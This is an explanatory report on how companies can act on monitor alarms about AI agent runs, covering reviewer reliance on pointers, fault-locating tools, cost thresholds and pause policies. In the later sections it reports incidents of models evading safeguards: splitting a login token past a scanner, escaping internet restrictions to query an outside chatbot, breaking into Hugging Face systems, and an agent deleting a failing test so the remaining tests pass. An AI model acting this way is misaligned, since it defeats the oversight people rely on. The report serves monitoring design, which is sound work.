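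Kunar's 2022 experiments did not test people without an aid, but her earlier ones did. In the earlier experiments, when the aid left a cancer unmarked or marked it wrongly, people missed it more often than when they worked alone. People seem to search less carefully once they expect the aid to mark whatever matters.

One remedy is to show the box only after a first look. In Kunar's second experiment, this cut misses from 29% to 21% without increasing false alarms. The improvement came from images with a misplaced box. When the box was correct, people missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer. In the other experiment, volunteers could ask to see the box after their first look, and did so on only 34% of images. They made fewer false alarms than when the box appeared automatically, but missed more cancers. A company could have reviewers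 read each run before they see the step number, but this would lose most of the time the number could save.

Removing the marks doesn't stop people from relying too much on the aid. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present", that gave no location. Across four experiments with 152 people, volunteers raised more false alarms when the message wrongly indicated cancer. On average, they also missed more cancers when the aid had failed to flag them. The exception was a version that showed the message "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images, where people missed more of the cancers that had a message than of those that did not. Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain this result.

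The two kinds of cue seem to work differently. In Kunar's experiments, a correct box improved people's sensitivity. In Patterson and Kunar's, people were on average no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue among images with a warning than among images without one, but the warning made them much more willing to answer "cancer". We would expect this from an alarm without a location, because it gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them look.

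### Marked regions in radiology

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct written advice on chest X-rays, including a suggested diagnosis, with or without a mark on the image showing where the problem was. With the mark, diagnostic accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher among doctors in internal and emergency medicine. It was 3.4 points higher among radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance, though the mark seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

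A reviewer of agent runs may gain more from a marked location than these doctors did, because the doctors already knew from the written advice what was wrong. Someone who reads "collapsed lung" knows roughly where to look, but someone who sees only a suspicion score of 0.91 does not. All of the advice in this experiment was correct, though, so the experiment did not measure how much harm a wrong mark would do.

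In another online experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was wrong on two of the X-rays. Part of the experiment compared two kinds of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. The table shows how often they reached the correct diagnosis and how long they considered the advice.

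| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Marked region | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Similar case | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Marked region | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Similar case | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Marked regions led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. They led to slightly fewer when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance, and the experiment had too few such cases to tell. The physicians with marked regions also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they checked it less. They didn't rate the advice as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the marked regions influenced them. Everyone received some explanation, so these results can't show whether a marked region is better than an alarm with no explanation.

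Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the AI system's advice was right than on how the system explained it. They were correct about nine times in ten after right advice and about one time in four after wrong advice.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared AI verdicts with and without a location. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They had no AI in the first session. In two others, each image was marked only "Normal" or "Abnormal", and in the last, every "Abnormal" image also had a box around the suspicious area. When an "Abnormal" verdict was correct, radiologists sent more patients for a scan if the image also had the box.

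Bernstein and colleagues deliberately set the AI's verdict to "Normal" for four cancers. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these when they worked alone, 33% with the plain verdict, and 20.7% in the session with boxes. The drop from 33% to 20.7% is odd, because an image that the AI calls normal has no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which left more for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every image three times. Each percentage also comes from only 20 readings, so the difference amounts to two or three missed cancers, which is too few to conclude much from.

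*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI verdicts on medical images. Explanations that highlight parts of the image, such as heat maps, often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear.

A heat map shows which areas influenced the model, which may not be the areas where the disease is. This could help people reject false alarms. If the model called a lung diseased because of a label in the corner of the X-ray, a radiologist who sees the label highlighted can dismiss the verdict. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested a system that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. After a wrong prediction, users' confidence fell further if they could see the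 areas the system had relied on, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure of the difference.

### Programmers with a list of suspect lines

Debugging resembles a payment reviewer's work more than baggage screening does. Some debugging tools run a program's tests and rank its lines of code by how likely they seem to contain the fault. A line ranks high if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. The programmer already knows that the alarm is true, and the ranking suggests where the problem is.

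In 2011, Chris Parnin and Alessandro Orso asked 34 graduate students to find two bugs, one with such a list and one without. The list did not make the students faster overall, but it helped the strongest programmers with the easier bug. Moving the faulty line up or down the list made no clear difference. The students jumped between lines that looked relevant instead of working through the list from the top, as researchers had assumed they would. Most of those who opened the faulty line did not yet understand what was wrong with it and kept investigating for another ten minutes on average.

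Two 2016 replies reached opposite conclusions. Xie and colleagues gave 207 participants 17 debugging tasks and found that lists of suggested lines tended not to make debugging more efficient. Participants usually looked at a suggested line for only a few seconds and learned little from it. Xia and colleagues objected that both earlier experiments had relied on students and small programs. They gave 36 professionals 16 real bugs from four fairly large open-source projects. Some professionals had an accurate tool, some had a mediocre one, and some had none. Both tools saved substantial time.

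The size of the programs could explain much of the disagreement. Someone can read most of a small program anyway, so a list saves little reading, but in a large program even a mediocre list rules out thousands of lines. By that reasoning, a step number should be more useful in a 120-step run than in a ten-step run, but AI monitors also seem to locate mistakes least accurately in longer runs.

Parnin and Orso's result also suggests that the luggage findings may not fully apply to reviewing an agent's steps. A screener who looks inside a correct frame can usually recognise a gun at once, but a reviewer who opens step 12 may see an edit to a configuration file that looks reasonable. The reviewer would learn that the edit was wrong only by reading step 4, where the user asked the agent to leave that file alone. The right step number would then save less time than the search model predicts, and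 the reviewer might think the number was wrong.

### How accurate does a pointer have to be?

A right pointer helps and a wrong one can hurt, so there must be some accuracy at which a pointer starts to beat an alarm without one. Let $q$ be the share of true alarms in which the pointer is right. Let $H_0$ be the share of problems that people find when the alarm gives no location, $H_R$ the share they find when the pointer is right, and $H_W$ the share they find when it is wrong. If a wrong pointer does lower the share, a pointer helps people find more problems when

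$$q\,H_R + (1-q)\,H_W > H_0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{H_0 - H_W}{(H_0 - H_W) + (H_R - H_0)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the loss from a wrong pointer divided by that loss plus the gain from a right one. None of the experiments above provides all three figures for one task, so any estimate has to combine figures from different experiments. Gaube and colleagues found a gain of 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points from correct marks. The results from Huegli and colleagues suggest a loss of 8 to 16 points from wrong ones. Together, these give a break-even accuracy between 58% and 82%.

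The experiment with 220 physicians suggests a much lower break-even accuracy of 25%. Physicians did 7.5 points better with marked regions than with similar cases when the advice was right, and 2.5 points worse when it was wrong. But the true loss could be zero or several times larger, and the comparison was with another kind of explanation.

The students in the 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues provide a rough check. Their aid never missed a weapon, and its stated reliability implies that direct cues marked the right object in about three quarters of the bags that contained a weapon. This accuracy was enough to help novices but made little difference to professionals. Again, the experiment compared the aid with no aid, not with an alarm that gave no location.

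These figures are too far apart to give a company a standard for its monitor. They differ partly because people react differently to a wrong pointer, and this can matter more than the pointer's accuracy. Suppose the company's reviewers find 80% of problems when they read a flagged run without a pointer, and 95% when the pointer is right. When it is wrong, a share $s$ of them check the marked step, find nothing and close the case. The others read the whole run and find 80% of problems as usual. The pointer then helps them find more problems only if

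$$s < \frac{q\,(0.95-0.80)}{(1-q)\times 0.80}.$$

AI judges named the right step in roughly 20% to 40% of their true alarms on software runs. If the pointer is right 30% of the time, $s$ has to stay below 8%, so more than nine in ten reviewers would have to read the rest of the run after finding nothing at the marked step. If the monitor instead marks a seven-step window that contains the problem half the time, the limit on $s$ rises to 19%.

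Reviewers may well find that hard to keep up. One in 12 of the company's alarms is true. If the marked step is sound, the chance that the run is bad falls to about one in 17, even for a reviewer who recognises every fault they read. Most reviewers who stop there will have closed the case correctly, and nobody will tell them about the cases they closed wrongly. The share of reviewers who stop early could easily rise from 5% to 50% without the team noticing. At 50%, a pointer would have to be right 73% of the time to match an alarm without one.

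This calculation counts only the problems found. A company that can't read every flagged run in full might accept more misses per alarm to check more alarms, and even a weak pointer could then be useful.

None of these experiments involved people reviewing an AI agent's run, which is a very different task. The luggage and mammogram experiments gave people seconds to search a picture, and between 10% and 50% of the images contained a target. A reviewer spends up to 40 minutes on a text in which one step may make sense only in light of another. A pointer can therefore save more time, but the reviewer also has a stronger reason to stop early.

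A company could measure the effect on its own reviewers. It would plant known faults in some runs, show the step number to a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and make some of the numbers wrong. It would then compare how many faults each group found, separately for right and wrong numbers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90% in the share of faults found, it would need about 200 faulty runs per group, plus enough sound runs to keep reviewers from expecting a fault every time.

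## Can the location be found after the alarm has sounded?

After an alarm, a company can look for the location by running a second program, a locator, on only the flagged runs. The invented company's monitor reads 10,000 runs a day, but its locator would read only 218. Even if the locator processed five times as much text per run as the monitor, it would add only about 11% to the text processed each day. The steps it read would also be more likely to be bad, at about one in 480 compared with one in 20,000 across all runs.

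But most research on locators starts from runs known to have failed. About 200 of the company's 218 flagged runs contain no error, and a locator that must always pick a step will wrongly mark one as the error in each of them.

### Three ways to search a run

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares three basic methods on a test set called Who&When, which holds 184 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together on real-world questions. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team, and the run had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from a carefully hand-built team and had 5 to 130 steps. The right answer for each run is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these steps, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

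The simplest method is to give a language model the whole run and ask for the faulty step. Another is to show the model one step at a time, ask whether that step is wrong, and stop at the first yes. The halving method is to ask the model which half of the run contains the mistake, discard the other half, and repeat until one step is left.

The table shows how GPT-4o did when it wasn't given the correct answer to the agents' task, except in the last two columns, which average over tests with and without that answer.

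| Method | Short runs: exact step | Long runs: exact step | Long runs: within 5 steps | Tokens per long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 14% | 4% | 43% | 17,000 |
| Each step in turn | 15% | 9% | 34% | 88,000 |
| Halving | 17% | 7% | 36% | 35,000 |

These scores are very low. Zhang and colleagues put random guessing at 19% on the short runs and 4% on the long ones. The ranking on the long runs is also fragile, because the three methods were correct on two, five and four runs. On the longest runs, with 93 steps or more, all three scored close to zero.

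Judging each step in turn is less reliable in long runs because one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the mistake is at step 20, the search reaches that step only 38% of the time.

In the same study, GPT-4o did best on the long runs when it combined two methods. It first read the whole run to name the agent at fault, which it got right 57% of the time, and then judged only that agent's steps, one at a time. This found the exact step in 12% of runs and used 149,000 tokens per run. A company could do this more easily for 218 runs than for 10,000, but it would still get the wrong step most of the time.

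Newer models have helped with one of the methods. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the tests with GPT-5.1. Judging each step in turn found the exact step in 24% of the long runs, but reading the whole run at once found it in only 3%. Some of the apparent progress may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, because GPT-4o's score also rose from 9% to 17% in the repeat.

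### Forty steps in six questions

Halving looks attractive because the number of questions grows slowly with the length of the run. In a 40-step run, the search narrows to 20 steps, then 10, 5, at most 3, at most 2, and finally 1, so finding the step takes five or six questions. The model reads about 80 steps in total, twice the length of the run, which agrees with the token counts in the table.

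The weakness is that one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half for good. If the model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, a chain of six succeeds with probability

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53.$$

To reach 90% for the whole chain, each answer would have to be right about 98% of the time.

The company could ask each question three times and take the majority answer. A majority is right if all three answers are right or exactly two are:

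$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972, \qquad 0.972^6 \approx 0.84.$$

Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises the success rate from 53% to 84%, but takes 18 questions instead of six. If the model errs because something in the run misleads it, it will probably make the same error all three times. Voting gains nothing if the three answers always agree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that combining several automated readers does not by itself make the result reliable.

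Assuming that each answer is right 90% of the time is also optimistic. GPT-4o scored 7% on the long runs, which is roughly the success rate of a chain of five or six questions if each answer is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At 60%, voting raises the success rate of a six-question chain only from about 5% to 7%, even if the errors are independent.

Halving can fail even with better answers, because "which half?" has no right answer when the problem depends on steps in both halves. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder at step 8 to run a test, and at step 33 makes that folder public so that a colleague can download a log. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they expose the records.

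It is better to ask "had the run gone wrong by step 20?" and show every step up to that point. The answer changes from no to yes only once, at step 33, so halving can find that step, although an engineer might still prefer to change step 8. Showing the earlier steps also helps with ordinary mistakes. If step 12 is wrong only because of an instruction at step 4, the usual halving method discards that instruction after two questions, and all later answers are guesses.

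Agents repair many of their own errors, and some failures have no turning point, so a search may not find a single step where the run went wrong and stayed wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, have a decisive step that replaying the run can confirm. For one agent, this share fell from 36.4% to 2.3% when only the kind of task changed. A company should check how often its own failures have such a step before it pays for a search.

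### Asking narrower questions

Bi and colleagues built a locator called AgentScope that replaces the open question "what went wrong?" with many specific ones. It first turns the run into a graph, which records the purpose and action of each step and how the steps depend on one another. A language model then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure. For example, it checks whether an action fits the purpose stated just before it. AgentScope keeps every suspected failure until the end, then picks the one that best explains the bad outcome.

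To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues inserted faults into successful runs and kept 303 in which the fault made the task fail. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope identified the exact faulty step in 31% of these runs, compared with 3% for reading the whole run at once and 1% for judging each step in turn. AgentScope had an advantage here because the inserted faults came from the ten categories it checks for. On the long Who&When runs with GPT-5.1, it did no better than judging each step in turn (22% against 24%).

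Part of that shortfall comes from different definitions of the location. Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope picks the failure with the greatest effect on the outcome. With GPT-5.1, many of AgentScope's answers fell later in the same chain of errors than the mistake Who&When had marked. An engineer might find such an answer useful even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

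AgentScope is also slow. It took about 25 seconds on a 4-step run and 12.5 minutes on a 120-step run, where it called the language model 242 times. At 12.5 minutes per run, the company's 218 flagged runs would need 45 hours of computing a day, which the company could spread over several machines. All 10,000 runs would need more than 2,000 hours.

### Training a small model to find the step

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its training data came from terminal and software runs in which people had labelled each step correct or incorrect. The labels don't include reasons, so the team gave them to a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and had it write an analysis of each run. They regenerated any analysis whose verdicts didn't match the labels. They first trained Scout to imitate the analyses of 1,904 runs.

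It then practised by reinforcement learning. It wrote four analyses of each run, and the training strengthened whatever led to the better ones. For a run with mistakes, the reward was

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout labelled correct, $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labelled incorrect, and $v$ is 1 if its verdict on the whole run was right and 0 otherwise. The product matters because most steps are correct. A model that calls every step correct has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 0$. Averaging the two would give it half marks for finding nothing, while multiplying them gives it zero. If Scout catches two of four bad steps in a 40-step run and clears 33 of the 36 good ones, the product is 0.46 and the reward 0.62.

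Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs that it had not seen in training, 133 of which contained a mistake. They state that Scout located mistakes better than much larger models and that this skill carried over to science runs, but their text and tables contain no location scores for Scout. They also used Scout to pick the best of several attempts at the same task, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on 89 terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on 500 software tasks. Picking the best attempt requires judging each run as a whole, so these gains are better evidence that Scout can detect problems than that it can locate them.

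Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained another 4-billion-parameter model to give a verdict and identify the error step together. They needed far more examples than people could label, so they took successful runs, altered one step in each, and had a language model write a continuation that followed from the error. This produced about 31,700 faulty runs with a known error step, each paired with the successful run it came from.

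TrajAD had to name the exact step and quote text that roughly matched the error. It did both 53.75% of the time, while untrained models of similar size or twice as large stayed below 10%. The quotation was necessary because models had scored as high as 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong.

TrajAD detected errors in simulated household tasks almost as well when the team left those tasks out of its training. Its F1 was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version trained on them. But its location score was only 38%, compared with 53%. A company that buys a trained locator should therefore test how well it locates errors in runs by the company's own agents, even if it seems to detect errors well.

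### Inserted faults are easier to find

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest location score of all, using a program that doesn't try to work out whether a step is right. The program represents each step by the words, two-word phrases and short strings of letters it contains. From runs with a labelled faulty step, it learns weights that rank that step above the others in its run. It then scores every step of a new run and picks the one with the highest score, which takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

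RecordRoute identified the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives each run a reliable label, but it can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found that, in one of the agent systems, inserting the error left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

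RecordRoute probably benefits from such traces. It still scored 86.8% when Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words in each step, which would remove most of what a person needs to recognise a mistake. On agent systems not seen in training, it was right in 49.0% of runs, while always choosing the last step was right in 49.4%.

RecordRoute was much less accurate on mistakes that agents made on their own. On 218 such failures, which averaged 27 steps, it found the exact step 27% of the time. An untrained language model with 14 billion parameters found it 24% of the time, a difference of seven runs.

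It did somewhat better on the short Who&When runs, where it picked the faulty step 37% of the time and had it among its top three choices 78% of the time. Always listing the first three steps would have included the faulty step 52% of the time. Duan and colleagues' random choices were right in 12% of these runs, so Zhang and colleagues' figure of 19% for guessing may be too high.

*VERSE* (2026), which presents a system for improving the software around an agent, also tested its locator on both kinds of failure. The table gives the share of runs in which each locator named a correct step.

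| Locator | Inserted faults | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 91% | 37% (short runs), 27% (longer runs) |
| TrajAD | 54% | Not tested |
| VERSE | 37% | 23% |
| AgentScope with GPT-5.1 | 31% | 25% (short runs), 22% (long runs) |

The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the locators. All three locators tested on both kinds of failure did worse on natural ones. VERSE's 23% was measured by an easier criterion, which counted a choice as correct if it matched any step that people had flagged. A random choice would have been correct 10% of the time.

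Inserted faults can be hard to tie to an exact step. When the fault was a deletion of the decisive edit, *VERSE*'s locator identified the exact step only 4% of the time but came within one step 88% of the time. The deleted edit has no step of its own to find, and being one step off would hardly matter to a reviewer.

### What a repair program gained from the location

Wang and colleagues, in *Agent System Operations*, tested whether knowing where a run went wrong helps a program repair it. They gave an agent 32 small tasks, such as processing a refund, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered one decision, for instance by making the agent select the wrong customer's order. Some damage was permanent. The agent could correct an order it had changed by mistake, but it couldn't erase the record of the change.

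The experiment compared an agent without help to three versions with increasing amounts of help. The first learned only after finishing that its run had failed, and could then attempt a repair. In the second, a monitor also interrupted the agent when it detected a problem. In the third, the agent was also told which step had caused the problem.

| Help given to the agent | Correct result (of 96) | No unsafe action (of 96) | Both (of 96) | Average steps |
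|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 48 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Notice of failure at the end | 95 | 48 | 48 | 16.1 |
| Alarm during the run | 94 | 84 | 82 | 12.5 |
| Alarm and location | 96 | 84 | 84 | 11.2 |

When told only that it had failed, the agent corrected 71 of the 72 bad results, though it took twice as many steps. An alarm during the run mainly added safety, because it stopped the agent before one bad decision led to harmful actions. When also told the location of the problem, the agent repaired two more runs and took 1.24 fewer steps. The difference in repaired runs was not statistically significant (p = 0.50), and Wang and colleagues don't claim a general improvement in reliability.

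The locator identified the right step in all 72 faulty runs, but only 14 runs were still failing when it was added. In 12 of those, the agent had already done something irreversible, so knowing the location could help at most two recover, and both did. The comparison also understates the difference between having a location and having none, because an alarm that interrupts a run already gives a rough location. The error must have happened by then, and probably not long before.

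The conditions were unusually favourable. The tasks were short, each faulty run had one inserted fault, and the monitor raised no false alarms on the 24 fault-free runs. With so few fault-free runs, its real false-alarm rate could be as high as 12%.

### Repair by a program and review by a person

A repair program can recover from a wrong location more easily than a reviewer can if it can restore the agent's earlier state and has a reliable test of the result. It goes back to the named step, lets the agent continue from there, and runs the test. If the test fails, it tries something else. Liu and colleagues designed TrajAD for this kind of recovery but did not measure how many runs it would rescue.

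The location is useful here only if it costs less than starting again. Suppose a 40-step run went wrong at step 14. Starting again takes 40 steps, while resuming at step 14 takes 27. Let $q$ be the chance that the locator names the right step, and suppose that a wrong guess also wastes about 27 steps before the program starts again. Using the locator then saves work on average only if

$$27 + 40\,(1-q) < 40, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{27}{40} \approx 68\%.$$

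None of the locators in the table comes near this on natural failures. If the mistake was at step 35, resuming takes only six steps, and the locator has to be right only 15% of the time. Locating the mistake therefore saves a repair program the most when the mistake comes late. Going back a few steps too far only repeats some correct work, but resuming after the mistake leaves it in place, so a repair program should start a little before the step that the locator identifies.

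Many runs don't meet these conditions. A program can't unsend an email the way it can restore a code folder. If the agent's mistake was to delete a failing test, the remaining tests will pass with or without a repair. False alarms add another risk, because a program that tries to repair the company's 200 or so problem-free runs could break working code or issue a refund twice.

A reviewer usually has no quick way to check whether the locator named the right step, and may stop reading after finding nothing there. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that automated tools rank the likely steps and a person sign the final judgment, with the tool's suggestion recorded separately. For minor, transient failures, it accepts a tentative automated label. It also advises ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before blaming the agent, which a locator cannot do if it can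 only choose among the agent's steps.

Locators may be more useful to engineers who look at many failures together. In the long Who&When runs, all three basic methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they rarely named the right step. That could be enough to decide which agent to fix first. But this test is fairly easy, because the same few agents in such teams are often to blame, and Bi and colleagues point out that a method can score well by guessing those agents.

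## What should happen when an alarm comes without a location?

Locators still identify the wrong step for most of the mistakes that agents make by themselves. The payment company therefore has to decide what to do about each of its 218 daily alarms before anyone knows whether there is a problem or where it is. It could have a person read the run, but that is expensive, and there are other options.

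### Responses that need a location and responses that don't

| Response | Needs a location? | Main cost if the run is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm for pattern analysis | No | Almost nothing |
| Move the run up the review queue | No | Other runs wait longer |
| Order a second automatic check | No | Computing and a short delay |
| Pause the run, or hold back its result | No | Delay |
| Withdraw some of the agent's permissions | No | The agent may be unable to finish |
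| Repeat the task | No | The price of a second run |
| Undo the whole run | No | All the good work |
| Correct a step | Yes | A good step gets worse |
| Undo part of the work | Yes | Later steps may stop working |
| Fix the cause | Yes | Time spent on a cause that doesn't exist |

Undoing a whole 40-step run removes the bad edit without anyone having to find it, but also discards 39 steps of good work. Correcting a single step preserves the good work, but only if it is the right step.

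Timing also matters, because pausing an agent only prevents harm that hasn't happened yet. If the agent is still working, withdrawing some of its permissions can be a good compromise. An agent that can no longer issue refunds can still read files and draft code while someone checks what it has done.

Sometimes it makes sense to stop the whole run even if somebody has time to read every step, because each step can look acceptable when the sequence as a whole is not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran. After several incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the entire run. The monitor can pause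 a session and alert the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false.

### The threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged run is faulty, which for an average alarm is the predictive value. Let $B$ be what a response gains on a faulty run, after subtracting its cost there, and let $C$ be what it costs on a sound run. On average, the response is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{B}.$$

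The left-hand side of the second inequality is the odds that the run is faulty, which are about 1 to 11 for the company's average alarm. Pausing a flagged run is therefore worthwhile if stopping a real problem is worth more than about 11 times the cost of pausing a sound run. If delaying a sound run costs $10, stopping a problem has to be worth more than about $110, which is plausible for payment software.

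Location affects the rule only through $B$ and $C$. If nobody knows which step to correct, correcting one at random has a $B$ of about zero, so it isn't justified even when the alarm is certain to be right.

A pause also achieves nothing unless the company follows it up. If the company holds back a run's code and releases it the next morning because nobody had time to look, it has delayed the work without fixing the problem. Somebody has to decide beforehand what happens to held code that nobody has checked.

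### Halting a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a default response to the company's most serious alarms. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They do not have to find the faulty step before pausing.

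A month after OpenAI published this rule, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the alarm was of the most serious kind, the job stopped about two hours later than the rule allows. The kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

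OpenAI now has a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and also halts output if the system itself goes down. According to the Japanese report summarising OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop.

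The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody decides to intervene. In September, much of the delay may have come before that decision, and a faster switch would not have shortened that earlier delay. In one case, OpenAI no longer relies on a person to decide. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically.

For alarms this serious, the threshold for halting a job can be very low. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If wrongly halting a job costs $10,000 and preventing such a break-in is worth $10 million (both figures are invented), halting is worthwhile even if the chance of a real problem is one in a thousand. A wider pause needs much better evidence. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable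 models until 1 October, which must have cost far more than halting one job.

A company that copies this approach should test that its alarms can stop an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate, which changes what the agent can do next, from an advisory review, which may record a rejection but still leave the action possible.

### A policy for one day's alarms

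The company can't use a raw score in the rule, because a score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of a problem. It first has to find out how often past alarms at each score were true. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, the 218 alarms include 25 with high scores (12 true), 53 with middling scores (4 true), and 140 with low scores (2 true).

Suppose also that a reviewer's time costs $2 a minute. Reading a sound run then costs $80, and reading a faulty one costs $41 on average. Finding a problem is worth $600, which includes the damage prevented and the chance to fix the cause. Reading a run pays when the odds that it is faulty are better than 80 to 559, or about 1 to 7. The odds for the average alarm are lower than that. If reviewers read all 218 runs, the company would spend about $16,700 to gain $10,800.

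There are two cheaper responses. One is a second automatic check by a stronger model, which costs $1 per run and flags 80% of the faulty runs it receives and 10% of the sound ones. The other is to repeat the task, which costs $10. Repeating a faulty run is worth only $300, because nobody learns the cause and the problem may return.

The company can choose between reading a run and repeating its task by applying the rule to the differences in cost and gain. Reading costs $70 more than repeating if the run is sound and gains $269 more if it is faulty, so reading is better when the odds of a fault are above roughly 1 to 4. The company holds back the code from all 218 runs and proceeds as follows.

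| Score | Alarms | True alarms | First response | Flagged again | Next response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 12 | A reviewer reads the run | – | – |
| Middle | 53 | 4 | Second automatic check | 8 (3.2 true on average) | A reviewer reads the run |
| Low | 140 | 2 | Second automatic check | 15 (1.6 true on average) | Repeat the task |

The reviewers read 33 runs in about 17 hours, instead of 218 runs in 139 hours, and find 15 of the 18 problems. The company repeats 15 tasks, one or two of which had faulty runs, and releases the code from about 170 runs that passed the second check. On average, about one of those 170 runs is faulty. The day costs roughly $2,400 in total.

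Responding to low-scoring alarms is worthwhile only because it costs so little. Checking a run, and repeating its task if the check flags it, costs $2 on average if the run is sound and gains $231 if it is faulty. The response therefore pays for itself when there is more than one faulty run for about every 115 sound ones. Low-scoring alarms average one for every 69. Unflagged runs are not worth a second check, because only about one is faulty for every 4,900 that are sound.

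These numbers are invented, and changing some of them would change which runs are worth reading. The oddities that fooled the first monitor may also fool the second check, so the company has to measure the second check's error rates on runs that have already raised an alarm. If the check flagged half of the sound runs in that group instead of a tenth, the odds of a problem in middle-scoring runs flagged twice would fall to 1 to 8, and reading them would no longer be worth the cost. If finding a problem were worth $10,000, reading any of the 218 runs would be better than doing nothing, and the number of reviewers would limit how many the company could read.

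OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar monitoring structure, with four automatic layers before any human response: probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews the output, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the general principle of sending each detection to the simplest mechanism that can check it and having every layer pass on the evidence the next one needs.

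### When more review makes things worse

The policy assumes that reviewers read the thirty-third run as carefully as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores what happens if they don't. Turan studies a guard that scores each action a coding agent proposes and either allows it or sends it to a person for approval. Turan labelled 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked.

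Turan first assumes a reviewer who never tires. The penalty is 50 points for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for asking about a safe one. With these penalties, the guard does best by sending almost everything to the reviewer, because under the threshold rule asking is worthwhile even when the odds that an action needs blocking are only 1 to 49, and two thirds of the actions in this set were not safe. A company whose agents mostly do harmless things would get a different result even with the same guard.

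Turan then makes the reviewer tire. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

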